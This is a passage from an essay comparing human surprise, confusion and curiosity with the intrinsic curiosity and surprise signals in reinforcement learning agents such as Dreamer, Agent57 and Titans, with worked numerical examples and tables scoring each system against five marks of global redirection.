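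Ensemble disagreement is high before the agent first pulls an unfamiliar lever. A person in that position would say that they don't know what the lever does. By this comparison, disagreement measures ignorance that more data would remove, and people can be ignorant of something without being confused by it.

A defender could answer that disagreement may rise after the mistake. Training on the open door might move the three predictions from 0, 0 and 0 to 0.4, 1.0 and 1.6, which gives a disagreement of 0.24. The signal would then follow the error, much as confusion seems to follow surprise. However, the method does not guarantee this, because predictors that share a mistake may also correct it together, keeping disagreement near zero throughout.

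### Who would be confused?

Confusion occurs in a single thinker who cannot make things fit together. Vazard and Audrin (2022), in *The Noetic Feeling of Confusion*, argue that it centrally involves experiencing the limits of one's own cognitive capacities. They say it arises because people monitor their own thinking and detect an obstacle to it.

No member of an ensemble does this. The member that predicts 0 for the lever has no access to the others' predictions of 1 and 2, and its own prediction is definite. Similarly, three weather forecasters in separate rooms could predict rain, snow and sunshine without any of them being confused.

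The natural reply is that the whole ensemble is part of the agent, so no single predictor has to be confused for the agent to be, just as no single brain cell has to be confused for a person to be. The agent compares its own predictions, computes how much they disagree and changes its policy in response. This is a simple kind of monitoring that requires no concept of belief or error. The agent registers disagreement in the same sense that an agent with the curiosity module registers prediction error.

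The reply answers the complaint about the separate predictors, but a person who receives all three forecasts may still not be confused. She may conclude that the weather is uncertain and take an umbrella. She becomes confused if she has reason to trust all three and cannot see how they could all be right. The agent does not become confused in this way, because it does not try to reconcile the predictions. It calculates their variance and trains each predictor separately on what happens next. This variance is closer to a measure of uncertainty than to a failed attempt to understand.

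Noordewier and Gocłowska found that confusion both attracts and repels, whereas disagreement used as a reward only attracts. Some designers instead subtract disagreement from the reward so that the agent avoids what it cannot predict.

### Persisting with a puzzle or giving it up

Vazard and Audrin note that confusion can end in frustration and giving up, but can also motivate the effort that a hard problem needs. In an agent, the counterpart of persisting would be returning to the lever while the predictors disagree about it, and that of giving up would be going elsewhere once the reward has shrunk.

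However, the reward shrinks in the same way whether or not the agent has understood anything. After training, disagreement is 0 at both the lever and the screen, even though the agent can predict the door but not the next image. A person would probably feel satisfied with the lever and either frustrated or bored by the screen. The agent could distinguish the two cases by checking the remaining prediction error, which is 0 at the lever and 1.00 at the screen, but a reward based only on disagreement does not include this error.

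An agent may also persist for too long. If the predictors never converge on a difficult problem, and their disagreement is still 0.67 after a thousand attempts, the agent receives a reward of 0.67 for every further attempt. People are more likely to stop when they no longer expect to succeed. A designer could imitate this by rewarding disagreement only while it is falling. The signal would then be a form of learning progress, and the agent would leave a problem once it stopped making progress on it.

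The agent's leaving would still differ somewhat from a person's giving up. Someone who abandons a crossword remembers which clues are blank, and may return to one the next day when a word comes to mind. To do the same, the agent would have to record that the problem was unsolved, so that it could return after learning something relevant elsewhere.

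## Whether a curiosity reward changes anything besides reward

When the hidden door in the invented house first opens, a person in the corridor would stop, look and wonder what had happened. The agent with the prediction-error reward earns 1.00. The claim that the error does nothing else to redirect the agent rests on a short argument:

1. In standard designs, the curiosity signal enters the agent only as reward.
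2. Reward affects behaviour only through later updates to the policy and the value estimates.
3. Global redirection needs effects on several subsystems while the event lasts.
4. Therefore, the curiosity signal does not cause global redirection.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject at least one premise. Each premise sounds plausible in the abstract, but a surprise might affect an agent with a world model in ways that the reward formula does not show.

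### One surprise inside a Dreamer agent

Keller and colleagues built their curious agents on the third version of Dreamer, as did Khanzada and Kwon. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes this version in detail. The agent's internal state has two parts. The recurrent state, h, is a list of numbers that summarises the past, which the agent updates at every step. The second part, z, describes the present. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), which introduced the second version of Dreamer, distinguishes two forms of z. The model computes the predicted state before it receives the current image, and the corrected state using that image.

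Suppose the agent pulls the lever for the first time and the hidden door opens:

1. The agent updates h from its previous state and its action. It has not yet received the new image, and the state that it would predict from h contains a solid wall.
2. The image arrives and shows an open door. An encoder combines the image with h to produce the corrected state.
3. The policy reads h and the corrected state, then selects an action. It does not simulate the consequences first.
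4. The agent stores the experience in a replay buffer, from which it will later draw training data.
5. When the next training step comes, the agent takes a batch of stored sequences and updates the world model. Part of this update depends on the difference between the predicted and corrected states.
6. The world model imagines short sequences that begin from stored states, and the curiosity module gives each imagined step a reward.
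7. These rewards update the value estimates and the policy.

Dreamer chooses each action using only h and the corrected state. It can therefore act on the open door without calculating that its prediction was wrong, because it does that calculation only during training.

The reward is also less directly tied to the event than the simple example suggests. Keller and colleagues calculated curiosity rewards on imagined steps, so the agent gets no curiosity reward just because the real door opens. This is true even of their reward for raw prediction error. An imagined step has no real observation to check against, so the agent compares a separate predictor's prediction with the next state that the world model generates.

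Training steps also happen less often than actions. In the Atari games, Hafner and colleagues performed one training step for every 128 frames, or a little over two seconds of play, whereas Horstmann's surprised participants stopped tapping in about a fifth of a second.

### What training does with the mismatch

The comparison in step 5 is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same kind of quantity as Bayesian surprise, but it measures a change in beliefs about the present scene. For example, if the model gives a 98% chance that the wall is solid and the image changes this to a 98% chance that a door is open, the divergence is about 3.74 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). An ordinary step in the corridor might move a belief from 98% to 99%, a divergence of only 0.003 nats.

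Dreamer ignores this part of the training loss when the total falls below 1 nat. The opening door would exceed this threshold and the corridor would not. The cognitive-evolutionary model of surprise has a similar threshold, which determines when a mismatch interrupts a person. A mismatch above Dreamer's threshold contributes to a particular kind of learning but does not interrupt what the agent is doing.

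Two other features limit how much a single surprise can change the model. Dreamer adds a small uniform probability to its predictions of z, so no outcome has zero probability and no mismatch is infinitely large. It also scales down very large weight updates, which makes a sudden revision of the kind Schützwohl observed in people even less likely.

Surprising experiences also get no special treatment in memory. Dreamer fills each training batch first with recent sequences and then with older ones chosen uniformly at random. In the Craftax experiments by Keller and colleagues, the settings imply that the agent trained on each step about 32 times on average, whether or not the step contained a discovery. Hafner and colleagues found that prioritised replay, which selects some experiences more often than others, improved Dreamer's performance, but they kept uniform sampling because it was easier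 to implement.

### From a reward to a preference

A simpler agent that learns directly from real rewards shows what happens to a value estimate. The prediction error at the door is 2.0 and β is 0.5, so the reward is 1.00. If the learning rate is 0.1 and all the value estimates start at 0, the Q-learning formula gives

new estimate = 0 + 0.1 × (1.00 + 0 − 0) = 0.1

The surprise changes one number from 0 to 0.1. The table continues the example as the world model learns about the lever, assuming the state after each pull still has no estimated value.

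| Pull | Prediction error | Reward | Value estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.0 | 1.00 | 0.100 |
| Second | 1.2 | 0.60 | 0.150 |
| Third | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.160 |
| Fourth | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.149 |

The value estimate never rises above 0.16, although the first pull earned a reward of 1.00. The world model learns what the lever does before the estimate has risen far, and the estimate falls from the fourth pull onwards. A higher learning rate for the estimate would make it rise faster.

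A curiosity reward can also make a location less attractive to the agent. The agents in *Curiosity-Critic* used a similar rule with a learning rate of 0.05, and the value of every location started at 3.0. Ignoring that experiment's reward rescaling, a reward of 1.00 for a surprising discovery would lower the location's estimated value from 3.0 to 2.9.

A small change in value can still have a large effect on behaviour. If every other action has an estimated value of 0, an agent that always chooses the action with the highest estimate will pull the lever the next time it stands there. The combined effect of many curiosity rewards can also be large. After curiosity-driven play in Craftax, the best agent tested by Keller and colleagues needed 500,000 steps of task practice to reach a score that took an agent trained from scratch about 3.11 million steps.

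A local bonus can therefore be powerful. The argument concerns how the bonus works, which is by changing what the agent will prefer later.

### Does the signal enter only as reward?

The agents in these studies separate curiosity from the rest of the system more strictly than the formula for total reward suggests. Keller and colleagues trained one policy on curiosity rewards and another on task rewards, and never added the two rewards together. They also prevented the curiosity module's training from changing the world model, so the module could affect the world model only by changing which experiences the agent collected.

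This separation holds even when the curiosity module has a memory. The most successful reward in Craftax, Never Give Up, multiplies a novelty score from RND by a measure of how much a state differs from other recent ones, so the module must keep a record of recent states. In the version that Keller and colleagues used, however, the module uses this record only to calculate the reward and does not pass it to the policy.

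There is a clearer exception if "the signal" means the prediction error and not the reward. In the curiosity module of Pathak and colleagues, the error that becomes a reward also trains the forward model. Dreamer also trains its world model on the mismatch between predicted and corrected states. The first premise is therefore true of the curiosity reward but false of the prediction error. This does not show that the error redirects the agent, because training the model also happens after the event.

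The recurrent state poses a more serious problem for the argument. The corrected state changes as soon as the image of the open door arrives. The policy takes this state as input, and so can the networks that estimate value, predict reward, reconstruct the image and predict whether the episode will continue. The state also helps determine h at the next step. One unexpected event therefore changes the input to many parts of the agent without changing the network's weights. This looks a lot like the system-wide signal in the human model.

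These parts may receive only the corrected belief, however. The corrected state represents an open door both the first time the lever opens it and the hundredth, and that information is useful to the policy each time. But a person can learn that a door is open without being surprised. If the corrected state carried nothing else, Dreamer would broadcast that the door was open but not that this was unexpected.

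A defender can reply that the policy also reads h. The agent calculates h before it receives the image, and the world model can derive its prediction from h. Together, h and the corrected state therefore contain the information the policy would need to work out the mismatch, but the policy would still have to make the comparison.

A trained policy might learn to compare its predictions with what it observes if unexpected events called for different actions from expected ones. Researchers could test this by showing an agent the same view after histories that made it predictable and after histories that did not. They would then need to check whether the agent's response depended on the size of the mismatch and not on some other difference between the histories. Unless such a test succeeds, the evidence supports only the weaker claim that Dreamer broadcasts a corrected belief from which its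 surprise may be recoverable.

A designer could send the prediction error directly to the policy as an input, although the policy would still have to learn what to do with it. Keller and colleagues did something similar with another kind of intrinsic reward, which encourages an agent to develop distinct skills. They gave the policy an extra input that specified which skill to perform.

### Investigating without further training

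Some agents seem to contradict the premise that reward affects an agent only through later updates to its weights. In meta-reinforcement learning, an agent trains on many related environments until it learns how to learn about a new one. Its weights can then stay fixed while its recurrent state stores what it has found so far in the episode, which changes what it does next.

An agent might train in thousands of houses, each with three levers, one of which opens the exit. The arrangement of the levers changes from house to house. In a new house, the agent can explore without a weight update. It pulls the left lever and nothing happens. Its recurrent state now contains this result, so it tries the middle one. A hatch opens in the ceiling, which the agent did not predict, and it climbs up to look because unexpected openings often led to exits during training.

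The agent changed its behaviour right after a surprise, but a curiosity reward for the hatch did not cause the change. The agent would have climbed through the hatch even if a designer had disconnected the curiosity module beforehand, because rewards in earlier houses had taught it to investigate. In the same way, praise may teach a child to look into strange noises, and the child can later do so without being praised.

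This example is therefore consistent with the second premise but rules out a stronger conclusion, because an agent trained on curiosity rewards may respond to surprise immediately, even though the reward for that surprise could affect the agent only later. In some meta-reinforcement learning designs, the network also receives its latest reward as an input. If that input included the curiosity reward, the reward could change the agent's next action through its recurrent state, and the premise would be false. Dreamer's published equations contain no such input.

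Recent results show how much behaviour can depend on recurrent state, but they do not quite show an agent investigating a surprise. Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer in Minecraft, where reaching a diamond required the agent to find or make a series of 12 items. Each episode lasted up to 36,000 steps and took place in a new, randomly generated world, so Dreamer could not succeed by memorising one map. It discovered diamonds in all ten training runs, each of 100 million steps.

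However, the agent kept training during these episodes, so its weights were still changing. Its observations also included the largest number of each item it had held during the episode. This record showed how far it had progressed, so the agent had less to remember.

The driving experiment by Khanzada and Kwon is cleaner in this respect. They froze their agents before testing them in an unfamiliar town, so the policies must have responded to new streets and traffic without learning from them. But the agents received no destination or directions, and the researchers describe the agents' success as low-level driving, not navigation. An agent can stay in its lane in a new town without finding out why something unexpected happened.

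Dreamer's memory may also not be good enough for long investigations. When Keller and colleagues gave policies more training in imagination in Craftax, immediate performance improved up to 50,000 updates, but the agents then adapted less well to new experience. After 500,000 updates, the immediate benefit had disappeared and adaptation was much worse. They attribute this to Dreamer's difficulty with tasks in which one achievement depends on several earlier ones, and suggest that further progress may need a more persistent memory, which would let an agent reinterpret earlier observations as it learned.

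### How far a reward reaches

Another objection is that "only a reward" may still have very wide effects. In animals, neurons that release dopamine respond to unexpected rewards and connect to many parts of the brain. Moerland and colleagues describe similarly wide connections in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain involved in reward. It receives information from most of the senses and sends signals to areas that control movement and bodily responses. Some of its neurons respond mainly when an expected reward does not arrive.

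Research on zebrafish also links curiosity to activity throughout the brain. Keller and colleagues cite a study in which a model driven by short-term and long-term novelty reproduced both the animals' exploration and their whole-brain activity. This match fits poorly with the idea that curiosity is always confined to one small part of a system, though it does not show that a novelty signal caused all the activity.

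Artificial rewards can have broad effects too. In ordinary Dreamer, the task reward trains the policy and the value estimate, and shapes the world model, which learns to predict that reward. In the agents that Keller and colleagues tested, the curiosity reward trained only the exploration policy and that policy's value estimate.

Even a reward that trained every network would differ from an interruption, because a reward can change all of an agent's weights without stopping its current action. Similarly, a change to next year's pay scale may eventually affect what every employee does, but nobody has to stop working when the company announces it.

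Dopamine affects current behaviour as well as learning. People with Parkinson's disease, which destroys dopamine neurons, have difficulty starting movements. This is good evidence that reward-related signals in brains do more than a local bonus does, but it does not show that the reward in a reinforcement learning algorithm has the same effects, because that reward has only the connections its designers gave it.

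A stronger version of the objection is that a curiosity reward's effects over the whole of training should count as global redirection. Over thousands of steps, a curious agent visits different places, receives different images and stores different memories, and its world model learns from this experience. Its observations, memory, actions and learning therefore all change together.

A curiosity reward has a real and broad effect, but the effect is more like a lasting interest shaping someone's education than like momentary surprise. A change that emerges over 100,000 steps cannot help an agent deal with a door while it is opening. The requirement that the effects occur during the event comes from the evidence about people, whose surprise can interrupt them at once and fade by the next trial.

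### When learning stops

People sometimes call an agent curious long after its training has ended. Designers often switch off learning before deployment so that the agent's behaviour will not change unexpectedly. The parts of the agent they keep then determine what remains of the curiosity signal.

The frozen driving agents that Khanzada and Kwon tested still followed the exploration policy, which had been trained on curiosity rewards. The policy also continued to receive an updated recurrent state, so each new image could change its next action. But the eight predictors that measured disagreement no longer affected its actions.

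Keller and colleagues kept less of the agent. Before task practice, they discarded the task policy and its value estimate and trained new ones, but kept the world model and stored experience. The old curiosity rewards could then affect the new policy only through what the agent had learned and recorded while pursuing them.

| What designers keep | What happens when an unexpected door opens |
|---|---|
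| Curiosity module, with learning on | the agent corrects its state and can later learn from a curiosity reward |
| Frozen policy and world model | the agent corrects its state and acts on habits from training |
| Frozen policy, world model and curiosity module | the same, and the module may calculate a signal that nothing uses |

A frozen agent, which can no longer learn, differs from one that has nothing left to learn in familiar surroundings. Moerland and colleagues note that an artificial emotion may persist after learning has converged, since its source can be a lasting feature of the agent's situation. An agent that has mastered a house but can still learn would get a new curiosity reward if someone rebuilt one of the rooms. A frozen agent's error might rise just as high, but the agent couldn't learn from it.

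In a standard curious agent, switching off learning removes everything that the curiosity reward could do in response to a new event. Surprise in people does not seem to depend on lasting learning in this way. Suppose a patient has taken a drug that will make her forget the whole afternoon. If a panel in the wall swung open, we would still expect her to stop talking and turn towards it. The event could redirect her thoughts and actions without leaving a lasting memory.

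### The standard agent and the five marks

The table scores the corrected state and the reward separately in a Dreamer agent that has a curiosity module and is still learning, because readers could easily mistake effects of the corrected state for effects of the reward.

| Mark | Curiosity reward | Corrected state |
|---|---|---|
| Interruption | no | no |
| Breadth | no, it reaches only the exploration policy and its value estimate, through training | yes, but possibly as a belief without surprise |
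| Reallocation | no | no |
| Immediacy | no | yes |
| Resolution | partly | no |

The curiosity reward partly shows resolution because it usually falls as the event becomes familiar. But the fall follows training rather than the discovery of an explanation, and if the reward is raw prediction error, a noisy television can keep it from falling. The corrected state does not resolve in this way, since it keeps representing the open door as long as the door matters to the agent's predictions.

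The agent processes a surprising image with the same networks as any other image and gives the stored experience no priority, so it does not reallocate its resources. An agent with a movable camera might turn towards the door and so change what it observes. But it would do this because its policy had learned to turn in that state, as the agent in the house of levers had learned to climb through the hatch.

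The lack of an interruption mechanism may not stop these agents from responding quickly to a surprise such as an unexpected door. Simon argued for such a mechanism on the assumption that a processor had committed to one goal and needed a way to stop. Dreamer's policy selects a new action at every step, and the driving agent did so ten times a second, so there may be no long action or plan for a surprise to interrupt.

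This is a reasonable defence of the design, but it does not give the curiosity signal the missing effect. If the agent changes course, that is because its policy has received a new state, and it would follow the same procedure after an entirely predictable image. The skill-learning agents that Keller and colleagues tested provide a better case, because each one selects a skill and keeps it for a set number of steps or a whole episode. The agent's individual actions can respond to what it observes, but a surprising observation does not make it drop the skill early.

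## Agents in which surprise changes exploration, memory or learning rate

In a standard curious agent, surprise affects behaviour only after training has turned it into a preference. Other systems use error signals more directly, to control how randomly they act, what they store or how fast they learn. Moerland and colleagues describe two common views of emotion, as a push towards some action or as feedback that shapes later behaviour. A curiosity reward fits the second view, but some of these systems also use the signal to change what they do next, which fits the first.

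### A camera that tracks its own progress

In *Tracking Emotions*, Schillaci, Ciria and Lara (2020) designed a learning system based on a theory of emotion in which changes in error matter as much as the errors themselves. According to this theory, people feel good when they approach a goal faster than they expected and bad when they approach it more slowly. If their errors do not fall over time, they become frustrated and turn to another goal. The researchers argue that an artificial agent could regulate its learning by tracking its errors in the same way.

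Their system controls a simulated camera that two motors move above a desk, and it has to learn which movements produce which views. One network compresses each image into 32 numbers, and another sorts the views into nine typical ones, which serve as goals. An inverse model chooses a motor command to reach a goal, and a forward model predicts the view that the command will produce. The system monitors itself as follows:

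1. Every 40 iterations, it tests the forward model on 200 stored examples and records the mean squared error.
2. It fits a straight line to the last 10 results. If the line slopes upwards, the model is getting worse.
3. The slope sets the exploration noise, a random amount that the system adds to each motor command. The noise grows when errors are rising and shrinks when they are falling.
4. The slope also changes the length of the error record for each goal. The record grows by one entry when the model is getting worse, up to 50 entries, and shrinks by one when the model is improving, down to 10.
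5. The system usually pursues the goal whose own errors are falling fastest. It changes goals when those errors stop falling, but keeps each goal for at least 50 iterations.

Schillaci and colleagues lengthen the record because they think an agent in difficulty should evaluate its progress more carefully. When the agent is doing well, it can use those resources for other things, and they suggest this may help explain how habits form.

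One signal therefore controls both action and memory without passing through a reward, and a related signal chooses the goal. But the signal responds slowly. The last 10 results span 360 iterations, so a single bad prediction hardly affects the slope. The test examples also never change, so if someone put a new object on the desk, the slope would respond only after training on the new views had altered the forward model.

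The error for each goal does not reflect an unexpected event any sooner, because the system compares the goal with the view that the forward model predicts, not with the camera image. The system also omits part of the theory, because it compares each slope with zero or a small threshold and never learns what rate of progress to expect. A person whose errors are falling at half the expected rate might be frustrated, but this system would register progress.

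### Adaptive noise against fixed noise

Schillaci and colleagues tested eight versions of the system. The versions differed in whether the goals were fixed in advance or learned during the experiment, whether the noise was fixed or adaptive, and whether the system made an extra random movement 3% of the time. Each version ran five times for 5,000 iterations. The table shows the five versions whose results they discuss.

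| Goals | Noise | Random movements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | adaptive | 3% | lowest errors of all eight versions |
| Learned | adaptive | none | errors fell, but less |
| Fixed | fixed | 3% | worse than both versions above |
| Learned | fixed | none | almost as bad as the worst version |
| Fixed | fixed | none | worst, with rising errors in the forward model |

The clearest evidence for adaptive noise comes from the second and fourth rows, because those versions differed only in their noise. But the fixed noise stayed at a small initial value, so the systems that used it may have explored too little. A fairer comparison would give the fixed version the same average noise as the adaptive one. The researchers never held the record length constant or changed the basic rule for choosing goals, so the contribution of each is unknown. They also call for tests on more complex robots.

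In one run of the best version, the forward model's errors began to rise about halfway through. The noise increased and the error records grew longer. Both changes reversed when the errors began to fall. This is closer to confusion than to surprise, because the system increased its effort during a lasting difficulty and reduced it afterwards.

### Tuning how an agent learns

Adaptive noise is one example of the broader idea that emotions tune the parameters of learning. In a reinforcement learning agent, these parameters include the learning rate α, the discount factor γ, the curiosity weight β and the amount of random action. A change to one parameter can have wide effects without carrying information about the event that caused it. Oatley and Johnson-Laird's system-wide signal works similarly.

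The direction of the effect also matters. Suppose an agent measures surprise from 0 to 1. It predicts that the hidden door in the invented house will not move, but the door moves 2 units, which gives a surprise of 0.9.

| Rule for the learning rate | Learning rate | New prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Equal to surprise | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 1 − surprise | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The last rule makes the agent learn least from the events it predicted worst. This can be sensible if most surprises come from noise. When an agent keeps updating a prediction at a constant rate α from independent random observations, the variance of its prediction settles at

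α / (2 − α) × variance of the observations

At a learning rate of 0.9, the variance of the prediction is 82% of the variance of the noise, so the prediction mostly follows the latest image on the random screen. At 0.1, the figure is 5%. But an agent with a constant rate of 0.1 would need 22 pulls of the lever to remove 90% of its initial error about the door, while an agent with a rate of 0.9 would need one.

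Whether an agent should learn more or less after a surprise depends on whether the surprise comes from chance or from something the agent can learn. Schützwohl's participants seemed to revise their expectations all at once after a change, which fits a rise in learning better than a fall. If an agent learned less after every surprise, surprise would still control its learning, but in the opposite direction from these participants.

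### Giving surprise directly to the policy

In the curiosity module, the policy receives no signal that a prediction has failed. In *Self-mediated exploration in artificial intelligence inspired by cognitive psychology*, Assunção, Castelo-Branco and Menezes (2023) instead tested an agent whose policy receives only the agent's surprise. They modelled their experiment on Vogl and colleagues' studies of confident mistakes.

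The researchers trained a network to recognise handwritten digits almost perfectly. They then gave it new images, half of them with false labels, so that it would give confident answers that contradicted the labels. They calculated surprise from the network's accuracy and a randomly chosen high confidence score. A second network, the actor, took this surprise value as input and output the number of similar images to examine next. The agent earned reward if its accuracy was higher on the extra images than on the first one, and if its surprise fell.

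Of 250 agents, 217 learned to explore more when surprise was higher, and the other 33 learned to explore less. Exploration rose by an average of 15.4% with greater surprise. In a parallel experiment with pride in place of surprise, greater pride reduced exploration by an average of 2.8%. Surprise enters the actor as an input, so it changes the agent's next decision as well as serving as a reward for later learning.

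However, the reward may explain most of this result. After a mistake, the agent's accuracy on that image is 0%. If the false labels are spread evenly, its accuracy on a batch of similar images should be about 50%, so examining more of them usually improves accuracy and lowers surprise. After a correct answer, accuracy starts at 100% and can only stay the same or fall. The agents could therefore learn to explore after surprises because accuracy on a batch is less extreme than accuracy on one image. They didn't need to look for the cause of the mismatch, which people often do.

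### Agent57 and the choice of how curious to be

Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) described *Agent57*, the first deep reinforcement learning agent to exceed the standard human score on all 57 games in a widely used Atari benchmark. It has no world model, and its curiosity reward is the novelty signal from Never Give Up.

At each step, Agent57's network receives the current image, its recurrent state, and the action, task reward and novelty reward from the previous step. If finding a hidden door had just earned the agent a large novelty reward, the network would receive that number before choosing the next action. Curiosity therefore enters Agent57 as an input as well as a reward. It is less clear whether this input affects the agent's choices, because a network can learn to ignore an input, and the component tests in Badia and colleagues' main experiments do not cover this one.

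Agent57 also adjusts how curious it is. It learns 32 policies, each with its own curiosity weight β and discount factor γ. These policies can behave very differently. In a simple test room, collecting a coin earned reward but ended the episode. The best policy for the task was to go straight to the coin, but a very curious agent did best by avoiding it and visiting the rest of the room.

A controller chooses one policy at the start of each episode and keeps it until the end. During training, it makes half its choices at random and bases the rest largely on task scores from the last 160 episodes. Novelty therefore does not determine how much weight it is given, and a surprise halfway through a game cannot change the policy. The controller does make curiosity somewhat more relevant to the task than a fixed weight would, because it chooses curious policies more often when they have led to better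 scores.

The controller also helped an agent with no intrinsic reward. When Badia and colleagues added a version of it, the number of games in which that agent beat the human score rose from 52 to 54. Agent57 needed 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of continuous play, to pass the human score in Skiing, the last of the 57 games. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) built on Agent57's design.

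### Breaking off to explore

Pîslar, Szepesvari and colleagues (2021), in *When should agents explore?*, let an agent change its behaviour in the middle of an episode. In exploit mode, the agent took the action with the highest estimated value. In explore mode, it either acted at random or followed a policy that sought novelty. It was more likely to start exploring when its recent value estimates had turned out to be wrong. To check this, it compared an estimate V from k steps earlier with the rewards it had received since then and its present estimate:

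discrepancy = | V(earlier state) − discounted rewards since then − γ^k × V(present state) |

Suppose the agent estimated a value of 1.0 three steps ago, has received no reward since, and now estimates 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.9, the discrepancy is 1.0 − 0.73 × 0.5, or about 0.64. If the current estimate had risen to 1.37, as it should when an expected reward gets closer, the discrepancy would be zero.

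This error concerns reward, not what the agent observes. A hidden door that opened without changing the agent's reward or value estimates would not trigger exploration. An unexpected success would count as much as an equally large disappointment, because the formula ignores the sign of the error.

The agent is more likely to switch when the discrepancy is larger, and it adjusts the probability to keep the average switching rate close to a target. With a target of one switch in 100 steps, a discrepancy three standard deviations above the mean gives only about a 12% chance of switching, assuming a bell-shaped distribution. Even an agent with almost perfect estimates would still switch about once in 100 steps.

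Pîslar and colleagues tested several versions on seven Atari games, with three runs per game. Agents that switched during an episode did better overall than those that mixed in single random actions or stayed in one mode for a whole episode. They also compared the informed trigger with a "blind" one that switched at random or after a set number of steps. In their main comparison of individual games, the informed trigger was clearly better than its blind equivalent only in Frostbite. The evidence is therefore stronger for switching during an episode than for using surprise to time the switches.

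Another trigger measured how much two separately initialised value estimates disagreed in ranking the available actions. In preliminary tests, it did slightly better than the value discrepancy. A signal similar to ensemble disagreement can therefore be used to interrupt an agent as well as to reward it.

In most versions, exploration ended after a preset number of steps. Ten steps take about two-thirds of a second in an Atari game, not far from the pause of about a second that Horstmann measured in surprised people. The people needed time to inspect something new, but the agent returned to exploit mode whether or not it had learned why its estimate was wrong.

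### Memories that surprise helps to write

Several newer systems use surprise to control what they remember. *Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) gives language models a memory network that keeps learning while the model processes new text. The idea comes from the finding that people remember events better when those events violate their expectations, as Schützwohl's participants did when they recalled the odd word.

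For each token (a word or part of a word), the model calculates two lists of numbers, a key and a value. The memory receives the key and tries to reproduce the value. The squared distance between its answer and the correct value is the loss. Behrouz and colleagues use the gradient of this loss, which shows how the memory's weights should change, as their measure of surprise. The memory then updates itself:

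new update = carry-over × last update − learning rate × gradient

new memory = (1 − forgetting) × old memory + new update

The model calculates the carry-over, the learning rate and the amount of forgetting from its input, so it also tunes the parameters of learning. Suppose the memory has a single weight of 0, the key is 1 and the value is 2. The loss is (0 − 2)², with a gradient of −4. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no forgetting, the weight rises to 0.4. If the memory fits the next token perfectly, the new gradient is zero, but a carry-over of 0.5 still raises the weight by another 0.2.

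Behrouz and colleagues added the carry-over because a surprising moment can hold people's attention long enough for them to remember what follows. But in this example the carry-over only strengthens the memory of the surprising token and stores nothing about the next one. Surprise can instead make people miss things that appear just after it, an effect called surprise-induced blindness.

The measure is also closer to novelty than to surprise in the usual sense. The key and the value come from the same token, so the loss depends on how unfamiliar that token is to the memory, not on whether the model failed to predict it. RND measures the familiarity of images in a similar way.

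This signal continues to have an effect after training, unlike the curiosity signal in a frozen agent. However, *ATLAS* (2025), which describes a related memory that measures surprise over a longer stretch of text, notes that such learning typically disappears when the system clears the memory.

Behrouz and colleagues report that Titans outperformed comparable models in language, genetics and forecasting tasks. The original code was not available, so Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) built their own small version for *Titans Revisited* and got more mixed results. In a film recommendation test, the memory raised the average score from 0.34 to 0.44, where 1 means that the right film always came first. An established model without this kind of memory scored 0.45. In a test of filling in hidden words, the memory raised accuracy from 5.2% to 5.5%, while a standard model reached 5.6%.

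Di Nepi and colleagues also froze everything in their model except the memory, which then learned from new text. Performance hardly changed over 50 passes through the text and then slowly declined. They suggest that the frozen parts may have kept producing keys and values that no longer suited the changing memory. Their model was much smaller than those in the original work, so the result may not apply to larger ones. But it does show that a memory can respond to surprise without improving the whole system's performance.

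### Surprise-gated memory in robots

*AURA* (2026) applies similar ideas to robots. The robot's policy reads from memory at every step, but the robot writes to memory only when a gate opens. A small network controls the gate, using a surprise signal, a summary of the current image and what the policy last read. The surprise signal is the memory's prediction error for the current image, relative to its usual level. Training discourages the robot from writing on more than 15% of steps, but allows more if the task requires it. Because the robot reads before it writes, a surprise can affect its actions through memory only from the next step onwards.

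The robot described in *Worth Remembering* (2026) uses Bayesian surprise to decide when to store detailed visual memories. The paper also discusses Curious Replay, which prioritizes stored experiences with a high world-model loss during training, and a method that uses the divergence between predicted and corrected states to detect unusual conditions after deployment. Dreamer calculates this divergence only during training. Calculating it after deployment would give a frozen agent a working signal of surprise, but the agent would still need a way to respond to it.

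Deciding when to store a memory is a separate problem from deciding how to use it. *Surprise-Gated Memory for Live Speaker Diarization* (2026) applies a surprise-gated memory to working out who is speaking in a live recording. In the earlier work it builds on, a surprise detector scored 0.966 at distinguishing new inputs from familiar ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But practising only on recent memories gave worse results than not practising on memories at all. The paper compares the gate to the orienting response, in which an animal or person turns towards something new and responds less as it becomes familiar. The program also responds less to inputs as they become familiar, but it does not turn towards anything.

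### The systems against the five marks

The table shows which of the five marks of global redirection the error or novelty signal has in six of these systems. For comparison, the curiosity reward in the standard agent showed only partial resolution.

| System | Interruption | Breadth | Reallocation | Immediacy | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schillaci and colleagues | partly: it drops a goal when progress stops, but only after a minimum time | yes: one slope controls noise and record length | yes: it keeps longer error records when in difficulty | no: the slope covers hundreds of iterations | partly: noise falls as errors fall, without any explanation |
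| Assunção and colleagues | no: surprise only sets the size of the next batch | no: it controls only exploration | yes: the agent examines more images of the same kind | yes: the next decision changes | no: the next image replaces the signal, explained or not |
| Badia and colleagues | no: each policy lasts for a whole episode | unclear: the value networks receive the signal but may ignore it | unclear: stored experiences get priority for value errors, not directly for novelty | possible: the signal is available at the next step | partly: the reward fades with familiarity |
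| Pîslar and colleagues | yes: the agent can leave exploit mode during an episode | no: the trigger changes only the mode | partly: steps go to exploration, but not to the event itself | yes: the switch needs no further training | no: exploration usually ends after a set time |
| Behrouz and colleagues | no: the model goes on to the next input | no: the signal controls only the memory | yes: surprising inputs change the memory more | yes: the memory changes during use | partly: the signal falls as the memory learns |
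| *AURA* | no: the robot keeps acting at every step | no: the signal affects only the writing of memory | yes: most steps leave the memory unchanged | yes: memory can affect the next step | partly: the error should fall as the memory learns |

Immediacy and reallocation are the most common marks. Breadth is rare because designers usually connect the signal to a single control. Only the mode-switching agent clearly interrupts what it is doing. Resolution is at best partial, because the signals that fade do so through familiarity or better performance, and none of the systems checks whether it has explained the event. No system shows all five marks, but these designs would allow an engineer to connect one signal to several controls.

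### Testing what a signal changes

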